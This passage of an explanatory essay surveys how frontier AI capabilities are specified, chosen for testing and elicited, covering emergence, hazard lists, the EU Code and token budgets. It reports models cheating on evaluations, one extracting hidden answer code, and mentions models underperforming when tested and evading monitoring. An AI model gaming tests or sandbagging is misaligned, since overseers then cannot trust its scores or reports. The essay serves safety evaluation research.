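They conclude that none of these holds for neural networks. The link between structure and behaviour matters most here. A programmer can read a routine that has not been run and see what it was for, but an inactive neuron has no stated purpose, and an active one may contribute to many behaviours at once.

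Stricter coverage measures find more errors. Sun and colleagues adapted aviation's condition-by-condition coverage to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, so that the tests have to show how a change in one neuron affects another. They generated tests for ten small networks, each at least 97% accurate at recognising handwritten digits. Depending on the network and the measure, between 2.4% and 21.1% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image makes the network change its answer. The tests clearly find errors that cannot be seen from accuracy alone. But they compare the network's label for an altered image with its label for a nearby image that people have labelled correctly, so someone must already know that the network's job is to name digits. A test like this would not show that a language model can do a job that nobody gave it.

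Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reaches a similar conclusion. Full structural coverage is too easy to achieve on a neural network, and it detects neither unintended behaviour nor missing requirements. He does describe how engineers found unintended behaviour by mathematically analysing a network that steers an aircraft away from others. As they expected, the network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it failed to turn away from an incoming one at the minimum distance. They could find this failure because they had written down what the network should do.

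Cofer thinks engineers may be able to justify a claim that a very simple network, with a few numerical inputs of known range, has no unintended function. They could use mathematical proof or test almost every combination of inputs. He judged in 2023 that engineers could not yet justify this claim for complex networks, such as those used for image recognition. A frontier model accepts nearly any text, and often images too, so its inputs are even harder to cover.

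### Do new capabilities arrive without warning?

The missing specification would matter less if developers could predict a model's abilities from its size and training. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), mostly at the AI company Anthropic, argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that a model's average loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers add computing power, data and weights, while particular skills can appear abruptly. They pointed to three-digit addition in GPT-3, an early language model that OpenAI trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the version with 175 billion got 80%.

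Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered many more cases that year in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They also warned that scoring might partly explain why these abilities seemed to appear suddenly, since a test that credits only perfect answers can hide gradual progress.

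In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) mainly argue that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose an answer is five tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent. The chance of a perfect answer is p⁵, so as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score climbs from 3% to 33% to 77%. When they rescored arithmetic tasks with a measure that gives partial credit, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

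This is a strong reply to the claim that skills appear suddenly. It is less reassuring about hazards, because harm often depends on an all-or-nothing result. A cyberattack with 20 steps, each of which must succeed the first time, works 12% of the time if the model completes each step with probability 0.9, and 82% of the time if the probability is 0.99. An attacker who can retry would do better. A developer who tracked the success rate per step could see the change coming, but only after deciding that this attack was worth tracking. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that progress on a known task can be smoother than it looks, but not how to predict which tasks a future model will be able to do.

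In evidence from 2025 and 2026, aggregate scores, which combine results from many tests, have tended to follow steady trends, while individual capabilities have sometimes departed from them. One reason is that a large change on one task has little effect on an average. If a model's success rate on one task out of a hundred jumps from 0 to 80%, the average rises by only 0.8 percentage points. A developer watching the average would see nothing unusual, even if that task was dangerous.

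The AI Security Institute tracks cyber skills separately, and in May 2026 it reported that two models had substantially exceeded its trends. Cyberattacks were already on its list, so the institute had misjudged the pace of a known capability rather than overlooked one. Even so, developers who schedule safeguards by such a trend could introduce them too late.

A model may also gain a capability that its developer did not set out to build. Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model with strong skills in finding and exploiting software flaws, to have those skills, and that they resulted from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Outsiders can't easily check this company's account of its own training. The account is also compatible with the model having learned a great deal about security from ordinary data, since programmers discuss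 flaws constantly and the same understanding helps people repair and exploit them. But if the account is right, even a developer with perfect records of its aims could not have identified this hazard from them.

### What remains of the four premises

Engineers can use a specification to claim that they have missed no hazard only if the design intent is written down and complete, the set of deviations is exhaustive, and the system does nothing beyond the intent. These four conditions hold to different degrees when a system is trained rather than programmed.

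People can still write down their intent. For a narrow component, they can state its function and intended operating conditions. For a general-purpose model, they can describe its purpose, the behaviour they want and the uses they forbid.

Developers can make the design intent complete only by making it vague. "Do not help anyone commit a serious crime" covers capabilities that nobody has discovered yet, which is an advantage over a list of functions. But it isn't an actionable specification in Goodloe's sense, because testers can't tell from it which tests to run. For a narrow component, the data fill in some of the missing detail, but they omit whatever wasn't collected.

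The set of deviations carries over best to trained models, at least for functions that people can name. A vehicle detector can miss a vehicle, misplace one or report one that isn't there, and a model that drafts prescriptions can fail to answer, answer wrongly or answer when it should refuse. Finding the causes is harder. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a NASA talk on European plans for machine learning in aviation, Brat listed two unsolved problems: what characterises a machine-learning failure, and how to represent a fault. Also, no set of headings produces deviations for a function that nobody has listed.

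The premise that a system does only what its designers intended holds partly for a narrow component, because engineers can restrict its outputs and consider the effect of each. It fails for a general-purpose model, and neither tracing nor coverage can make it hold. Aviation's Innocuity property allows extra functions as long as they have no unacceptable impact. But most of what a frontier model can do falls outside any detailed statement of intent, so its developer would have to show that these capabilities are harmless one at a time, without a list of them.

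## Deciding which capabilities to test for

Developers who can't determine a model's abilities from a specification have to choose which ones to test for, since they can't test for everything. Developers of frontier models mostly start with the harms they want to prevent and work back to the abilities that would make those harms possible. Like a HAZOP team, they find hazards by reasoning, but a HAZOP team starts with the design.

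### From a harm to a threshold

Suppose a developer is worried about ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. The reasoning runs through six steps:

1. Choose a harm. Patients go untreated because many hospitals lose their records at the same time.
2. Write the threat model. A small gang buys ransomware, breaks into each hospital's network, locks the records and negotiates a payment.
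3. Find the step that holds the gang back. Only two of its members can break into a well-defended network.
4. Name the capability that would supply that step. Here it is breaking into such a network from start to finish without a skilled operator.
5. Choose a test that stands in for the real attack. Testers build a practice network with similar defences and tell the model to reach the server that holds the records.
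6. Set a threshold. The developer decides beforehand that, say, five successes in 20 attempts will trigger stronger safeguards.

The step that holds the gang back determines which abilities are worth testing. Suppose the gang can buy enough ransomware for 1,000 hospitals a year and has the staff to negotiate with 200. Its two experts each manage one break-in a month, or 24 a year between them. The number of attacks per year is then

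min(1,000, 24, 200) = 24.

This number stays at 24 if a model writes better ransomware, but rises to 200 if a model can do the break-ins. Negotiation then becomes the limit, so even modest skill at negotiating by email would start to matter.

OpenAI takes much the same approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which explains how it complies with AI laws in California and the European Union. A model reaches the second of three tiers for cyberattacks if it helps small organisations by "removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI fixes in advance the test scores that would suggest a model has reached a tier. It treats a single round of testing as a lower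 bound on what the model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule this out.

The developer can miss a hazard at any of the six steps. It may not think of a gang that uses no ransomware but steals the records and threatens to publish them. It may be wrong about what holds criminals back, and so test for something they can already do. It may also describe the capability too narrowly. "Breaking into a network" might lead to tests of technical skill alone, although a gang could also get in by persuading a receptionist to reveal a password. The quality of the list therefore depends on how well the developer understands criminals and hospitals as well as models.

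### Codex: testing before listing hazards

OpenAI took a different route with Codex, a language model further trained on public code to write programs from a description. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* that they tested the model's abilities before they assessed its risks. They chose this order, which they concede may seem counter-intuitive, because a traditional risk assessment relies on assumptions about what a system can do and how it fails, and nobody yet understood language models well enough to make those assumptions.

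The team examined how Codex handled increasingly demanding requests. It could usually keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It followed simple rules, such as never dividing by zero, in short programs, but failed whenever a program had to coordinate several processes running at once. It was useful for producing standard code for machine-learning models. It could write a single function or module but couldn't design a whole system from a high-level description, such as the requirements for an aircraft.

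The hazard analysis then covered six sources of hazards: applications of the model, its alignment with what users intend, the design of the surrounding system, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. The team defined four kinds of loss:

- direct harm to people, property, the environment, rights or democratic structures;
- incitement, manipulation or radicalisation;
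- discrimination against a group;
- errors of judgement that damage people's lives.

They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its likelihood from A (frequent) to E (improbable). They had too little data to calculate probabilities, so they used the test results to inform their estimates of likelihood. Their sample of the analysis includes these three hazards:

| Hazard | Rating | Main controls | Rating with controls |
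|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious groups use Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems | 1E | Limits on the rate of use and on generating helper functions | 3E |
| Codex writes code that is biased against some groups | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, checks on training data | 2C |
| Codex adds further defects to code that already has a bug | 2B | Security analysis tools, targeted training | 2C |

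Under the team's rules, a 2B hazard is unacceptable and operations must stop until someone fixes it. A 2C hazard is undesirable, and senior managers decide whether to accept it. Hazards rated 1E or 3E are acceptable after a management review.

The tests' contribution is clearest for the weapons hazard. This hazard could kill people, but the team rated it improbable because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified problems. That rating applies only to the model they assessed. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that the risk may increase as the model advances, and they call for continuous evaluation to check it.

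The tests informed the likelihoods, but people chose the six headings and the four kinds of loss. Khlaaf and colleagues make a process-based argument for comprehensive coverage, recommending a team with backgrounds in safety, policy, security, engineering and law. They acknowledge that they couldn't say with certainty how proficient Codex was, because an expert had to interpret its outputs and changing one word in a request often determined whether the program was correct. The published analysis includes only the most pressing hazards to save space.

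Codex also had a specific purpose, writing code, which gave the team somewhere to start. They listed the possibility that people would use it for other things, but unlike the developer of a general-purpose model, they didn't have to organise their tests around that.

### Starting from the aspects of a system

Some researchers have looked for a starting point that doesn't depend on one system's purpose. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely an accident is by tracing the sequences of events that could lead to it. The classical method assumes that engineers can specify most failure modes in advance, according to the workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Wisakanto and colleagues instead use aspect-oriented hazard analysis, in which assessors work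 through general aspects of AI systems and ask what harm each could do.

The aspects fall into four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains (the people, institutions or parts of nature that the system affects). For a bank's customer-service assistant, these might include the ability to hold a convincing conversation (a capability), knowledge of how fraudsters exploit panic (domain knowledge), the means to send emails (an affordance) and customers' savings (an impact domain). An assessor who considers these together may notice that someone could manipulate the assistant into sending customers a fraudulent message from the bank's own address.

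Each category divides into groups and then into specific aspects. Assessors place clusters of hazards under each aspect, and individual hazards within each cluster. They fill in the lower levels from incident records, catalogues of threats in other fields and discussions with experts. For example, MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of cyberattack techniques, includes phishing, which uses deceptive messages to trick people into giving up access. An assessor could adapt this entry into the hazard of an AI system writing a tailored message for each victim, and file it under knowledge of psychology.

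Assessors then examine the aspects in three ways. In a bottleneck analysis, they hold every other aspect fixed, raise one to the highest level plausible for this system, and ask what new harms become possible. This resembles the search for the step that holds the gang back, but it starts from the system rather than a particular gang. They also consider how aspects interact. Finally, they distinguish hazards of incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. A HAZOP is well suited to finding hazards of incompetence because it looks for departures from an intent. It is less suited to hazards of competence, such as a model writing an excellent fraudulent email, because these need not involve a departure in any parameter like flow rate or temperature. Wisakanto and colleagues expect hazards of competence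 to cause the larger harms.

The top level of this taxonomy covers nearly everything, because an AI system that harms someone must have been able to do something, through some connection to the world, with an effect on somebody or something. But it covers this much because its headings are broad, and broad headings don't help evaluators find specific hazards. An undiscovered ability to design toxins, for example, belongs under "capabilities", but nobody could learn from that heading that the ability exists.

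Assessors can miss hazards at the lower levels of the taxonomy, where Wisakanto and colleagues describe their own entries as illustrative. How many hazards assessors find will depend on their expertise, how recent their catalogues are, whether they know from testing how far each capability could plausibly go, and how many combinations they have time to consider. A taxonomy with 60 aspects, for example, would have 1,770 possible pairs. The categories deliberately overlap, which produces duplicates but gives assessors more than one chance to notice a hazard.

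Wisakanto and colleagues say that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm, and they present the method as structured sampling. They accept less precise analysis of each hazard to cover more hazards, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The workshop paper credits the method with "systematic coverage of the AI hazard space", but the coverage is systematic only in the sense that assessors consider every heading. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett's warning that taxonomies without empirical data behind them can give a misleading sense of completeness.

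### What the EU Code requires

The European Commission published its Code of Practice in July 2025. According to its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary way to comply with the AI Act.

Companies that sign the safety chapter must search widely for candidate risks and then narrow the list. The European Commission has them consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents, damage to mental health, loss of privacy, harm to animals, concentration of power and non-consensual sexual images. To help signatories identify possible sources of risk, the chapter also gives non-exhaustive lists of 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 affordances or other factors, such as the number of users and the level of human oversight.

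A candidate stays on the list only if it is a systemic risk, meaning that it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The first condition could take serious harms off the list. If a small, old image generator can already produce fake intimate pictures, a signatory could conclude that the risk isn't specific to its newest model. The four risks that every signatory must assess (weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) stay on the list whatever the signatory concludes.

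For each risk on the final list, signatories write scenarios, gather information, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. They must also set measurable tiers defined in terms of capabilities, with at least one tier higher than the model has reached. They can use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four compulsory risks. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

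The model tests must include open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviours, capability limits and emergent properties. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, included such testing in its outline of a company framework based on the Code. The Commission places this duty in the analysis of risks that signatories have already identified, so a company could satisfy it by doing open-ended testing only within cybersecurity and the other listed areas. An unexpected finding can still change the list, because signatories must consider what they know about the model when they compile it, and the Commission expects them to repeat some steps. But the chapter doesn't specify how much open-ended testing is enough, or require any that is independent of the listed risks.

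### What the companies track

OpenAI's framework covers the same four risks as the Code and sets tiers for three of them. The upper two tiers are as follows.

| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on defended targets from a general goal |
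| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human help |
| Loss of control | Matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control |
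| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except those for AI systems improving themselves. It also still uses its Preparedness Framework, an older document describing its approach to the most serious risks, beyond what the law requires.

Ziosi and colleagues cite Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 frameworks as examples of a focus on weapons and on models' ability to do AI research and development. They also note that OpenAI's framework covers some propensities, such as deliberately underperforming in tests or undermining safeguards.

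Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026) compares documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. He finds that acute, quantifiable risks appear across the documents, but that most of the companies' voluntary frameworks omit harmful manipulation, even though the companies describe it fluently in documents the law requires.

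### What the lists leave out

Researchers have criticised both how companies make these lists and what the lists contain. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the companies' frameworks mention workshops, exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but don't describe any systematic method for identifying hazards. This finding concerns published documents, so a company may have an undisclosed method. OpenAI has since said that it uses "a variety of structured processes" and draws on sources including academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments, but it doesn't explain how it turns their advice into a list. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the search, or check it the way reviewers can check the minutes of a HAZOP.

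Ziosi and colleagues object that many companies focus mainly on capabilities, and to a lesser extent propensities, and examine affordances and the context of deployment less systematically. This can hide how a model's configuration, its users' access and its connections to other software affect the risk. Suppose two hospitals use the same model, one to draft letters that a clerk checks and the other to change prescriptions directly. A capability test gives the same score for both, even though the second use is riskier. Ziosi and colleagues also point out that performance tests are poorly suited to revealing some risks, such as those to fundamental rights. It still makes sense to test capabilities first, because a developer can do so before anyone uses the model and doesn't control how every customer will use it. But someone also has to identify the hazards of particular uses, such as changing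 prescriptions.

Maynard calls the risks that companies leave out "orphan risks". From the published record, he identifies four filters that a risk must usually pass to stay in a company's self-written framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and rated it on its own scale from low to critical. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, explaining that the framework now covered only specified severe harms, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would handle persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse instead. In May 2026, OpenAI covered much of the same risk again, as "harmful manipulation", in the document it wrote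 to meet legal requirements.

Maynard thinks regulators prompted the return, since he sees little evidence that the risk had suddenly increased. The dates fit this explanation. His four filters are an interpretation of published papers, which can't show how the companies weighed each risk internally. He also developed a draft of the essay with Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, one of the four companies, though he says he then spent three days rewriting it without the model's help.

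Other gaps affect fewer lives at once but are easier to confirm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and to intimate images made without consent. These harms are already known to be possible, so they are missing from the lists because of how companies set the scope rather than because companies overlooked them.

### Why developers keep the list short

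One reason developers track only a few risks is severity. A company that reserves its strictest procedures for the worst outcomes has to set a threshold, and the list of risks can change a good deal depending on how high that threshold is. OpenAI's 2026 framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A disaster that killed 500 people would meet that threshold but not the higher one in its 2025 Preparedness Framework.

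Tests before release don't suit every risk. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations. A persuasive paragraph looks much the same whether a charity or a foreign intelligence service requested it, and the signs of a campaign, such as hundreds of coordinated accounts, appear only once people are using the model. This argument is convincing as long as the developer can see how people use its model, but it doesn't apply if people can download the model and run it on their own computers.

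Some risks are also hard for a company to study. OpenAI points out that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, and that building one requires fissile material and specialised equipment. It therefore concentrates on biological and chemical threats, and tests biological capabilities first because the potential harm is greater.

Every addition also takes time and expertise, because a company that follows the Code has to produce scenarios, tests, estimates and acceptance criteria for each risk it identifies. A team with a fixed budget can study a known risk such as cyberattacks in greater depth or look for risks that nobody has listed. Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth because they think current methods overlook too many risks. Nobody can settle the choice by measurement, because nobody knows how large the unlisted risks are.

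These reasons help decide what to study first, but a safety case must also explain why each risk that the developer left out doesn't matter, or who else is dealing with it. Companies can record this in a risk register, a running list of identified risks. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a register also document the scope, assumptions and methods of the search, and how the entries change over time. If it included rejected candidates and the reasons for rejecting them, a reviewer could challenge a particular decision, such as leaving nuclear weapons to government specialists. But the register would contain no decision to challenge for a capability that nobody had thought to propose.

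## Measuring a suspected capability

Once a capability is on its list, a developer has to find out whether the model has it. In the example of the gang that attacks hospitals, the developer has a practice network, a server that holds the records, and a threshold of five successes in 20 attempts. Giving the model the task 20 times and counting successes could underestimate its ability, because a model with a vague prompt, no tools and little time may fail at something it could do in better conditions. Evaluators therefore run an elicitation study, in which they try to get the best performance out of the model before they draw conclusions from a low score.

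### The steps of an elicitation study

In 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) standardised how its teams run these studies. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises the resulting checklist, which covers experimental design, record-keeping, writing prompts and building tools. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

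The testers first define the task and how to score it. In the hospital example, they might define success as copying a marked file from the records server, and rule out shortcuts such as tampering with the scoring program. AISI also has its researchers choose a baseline (perhaps the model with a plain prompt and no tools) and a type of analysis, and run a small pilot study. Partial scores can show where a model gets stuck. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) scores attacks on one AISI practice network by how many of 32 milestones the model reaches.

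The testers also need a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If the model declines to attack the practice network, they will record a failure even if it could have succeeded. An attacker who steals the model or gets around its refusals would not face that obstacle. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards.

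Next, the testers improve the setup on practice tasks, which resemble the real test but don't count towards the result. They might tell the model to break the job into stages, give it a command line, or generate several answers and keep the best. They may also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated attempts.

METR (2024) advises testers to separate spurious failures from real ones. If a tool crashes on file names that contain a space, the failure is spurious, since any competent attacker would fix the tool, and testers can correct for it even in the final test. A model that keeps forgetting which computers it has already searched is showing a real failure. Testers should try to overcome real failures on the practice tasks, perhaps by giving the model a notebook, but should not correct for any that appear in the final test. According to *Safety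 case template for frontier AI*, testers should keep improving the setup until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings diminishing returns.

Testers with the necessary access can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task done well. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that no prompt revealed, but it can also teach the model something new, and it is often hard to tell which has happened. The distinction matters less if the developer plans to let people download the model, because users could do the same training.

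The testers then set a budget of tokens and attempts, which amounts to an assumption about how hard an attacker would try. AISI uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to match its effort to the resources of the people in its threat models. The reviewers scored the developer 75% on this point and asked it to specify those resources.

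The final test uses tasks that were not used in this preparation. Suppose the testers instead tried 20 prompts on the hospital network itself, with 20 attempts each, and the model's true success rate was 10% with every prompt. There would be a 59% chance that at least one prompt reached five successes by luck. The testers would then report that the model had crossed the threshold when it hadn't. Held-out tasks prevent this error, provided that their solutions haven't leaked into the model's training data.

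Finally, the testers report the score, its uncertainty and the conditions that produced it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, treats a capability claim that omits these conditions as a claim about only one test configuration.

### Why a score is only a lower bound

Let e stand for everything the testers did to bring out the capability, including the prompts, tools, training and budget. Let C(e) be the model's score under those conditions, and let C\* be the best score that anyone could obtain from it:

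C\* = the maximum of C(e) over every possible e.

The testers' own e is one of the possibilities, so

C\* ≥ C(e).

If the model breaks into the practice network in 12 of 20 attempts, the developer learns that it can succeed about 60% of the time or more, allowing for luck. If it fails every time, the developer learns only that C\* is at least zero, which was already known. A low score is informative only when the testers can also give a reason to think that C(e) is close to C\*.

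The difference between the two is the elicitation gap:

G(e) = C\* − C(e).

Nobody can observe the gap directly, because a tester who knew how to obtain C\* would report that score instead. If a second team uses better methods, e′, and gets a higher score, then the first team's gap was at least C(e′) − C(e), but the second team's gap is still unknown.

The definition of the gap also depends on which efforts count as elicitation. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, use translation from French as an example. A prompt can fairly ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but one that includes a French–English dictionary supplies the ability it is meant to reveal. They suggest that a model has a capability if it shows it under some reasonable prompt. They point out that this definition makes it difficult to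 establish that a model lacks a capability, since nobody may have found an effective prompt yet.

A developer can make the measurement easier by considering only the efforts that a particular attacker could manage. A criminal gang may be able to get much less out of a model than a national intelligence agency could. This is why *Safety case template for frontier AI* accepts limited elicitation for scenarios with unsophisticated attackers and requires a more thorough search for others. But the developer then has to be right about what the gang can afford and whose tools it can copy.

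### How much the setup changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

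Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. With both at the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so the scaffold alone accounted for a difference of 36 percentage points. The better result also cost less, about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

A tester who had only the Standard harness could have searched hard and still missed this. Raising the reasoning setting from low to the maximum increased the score from 17.5% to 62.7%, which could have seemed like the model's limit. With the Provider Adapter harness, the model scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off. More reasoning didn't always help either, since the model scored 35.2% on the Standard harness with no reasoning and 17.5% with low reasoning. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to show what a model can do with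 the features its maker designed for it. Someone looking for dangerous capabilities needs to know what the model can do with those features.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI staff kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI produced these figures itself and benefits from higher scores. Its staff investigated because the low scores puzzled them. A developer that gets a low score on a test of cyberattacks has less incentive to look for a fault, since the low score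 makes the model easier to release.

Researchers knew well before these results that setup matters. Greenblatt and colleagues cite several sources, including Davidson and colleagues' 2023 work, for the point that prompting doesn't reliably bring out a model's best performance. AISI refers to unnamed research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as training with five to 20 times the computing power.

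### Scores and token budgets

Testers can measure one part of the setup, the token budget, quite systematically. McFadyen and colleagues record for each run i its final score sᵢ (1 for a success and 0 for a failure on most tests) and the number of tokens κᵢ the model had used when it first reached that score. The average score at budget t is then

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of sᵢ over all runs with κᵢ ≤ t,

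where N is the number of runs. Suppose that two of 20 attacks on the hospital network succeed within 5 million tokens, and three more succeed only after 10 to 40 million. The score is 10% with a budget of 5 million and 25% with a budget of 50 million, so the choice of budget decides whether the model crosses the threshold.

The researchers gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much larger budgets than usual on five public tests. The models could also submit new answers after a wrong one, and in half the runs they learned whether each answer was correct. The table lists the average gain from the larger budget. Where the usual budget is a range, the table lists its upper end.

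| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

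The large gains varied widely between models and depended on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the models learned whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they didn't. Such feedback is unrealistic for an exam question, because anyone who can give it already knows the answer, but it is realistic for a break-in, where the attacker can see whether it worked.

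To judge whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the full budget with the score at half of it:

g = [S(full) − S(half)] / log₁₀ 2.

The value g converts the gain from the last doubling of tokens into a gain per tenfold increase. If a model scores 40% at 25 million tokens and 43% at 50 million, g is about 10 points. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as level when g is below 1. By this standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's short hacking challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. A level curve doesn't prove that a model has reached its ceiling. They stress that weak gains are a property of their procedure and that other tools or scaffolds might produce larger ones. GPT-6 Astra's results with two harnesses are an example.

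AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with the security company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on hacking tasks. AISI imagines a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If its success rate rises by the same amount with each doubling, it passes 25% at about 26 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 2 million would probably report a 5% success rate and no cause for concern.

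A criminal gang could afford these budgets. At 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, so 20 attempts would cost a few hundred dollars. Testing is more expensive than attacking because evaluators must repeat many tasks many times. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that a tight token budget lowers performance most on hard tasks, because the tokens a model needs grow with the time the task would take a skilled person. No model completed the practice network with 32 milestones, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI estimates that the most advanced models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks about two hours long with 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours long with 50 million. Newer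 models gain more from extra tokens, so a test with a fixed budget can underestimate them more than older ones. This evidence comes from hacking and software tasks, where a model can check its own work. The HealthBench result suggests that extra tokens help less where it can't.

### When the model cheats

More effort can't resolve a dispute about whether a run counts as a success. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of tasks, based on how long they take a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

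METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it treated these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures could understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without one. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

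METR still concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores shared by OpenAI. That may well be right, but some of the evidence came from the model's developer.

Cheating causes a further problem in tests of hacking. A model that finds a flaw in the test environment may fail the task as written while showing the skill that the testers are looking for. This problem affects more than one model and evaluator. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

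### Experiments with a known answer

Elicitation methods are hard to assess because nobody knows C\* for an ordinary model. Researchers can get around this by building a model with a hidden skill, measuring the skill's true level, and then asking people to recover it. They can then calculate the gap between the recovered level and the true one. These experiments are also relevant to the more worrying possibility that a model underperforms when it recognises that it is being tested.

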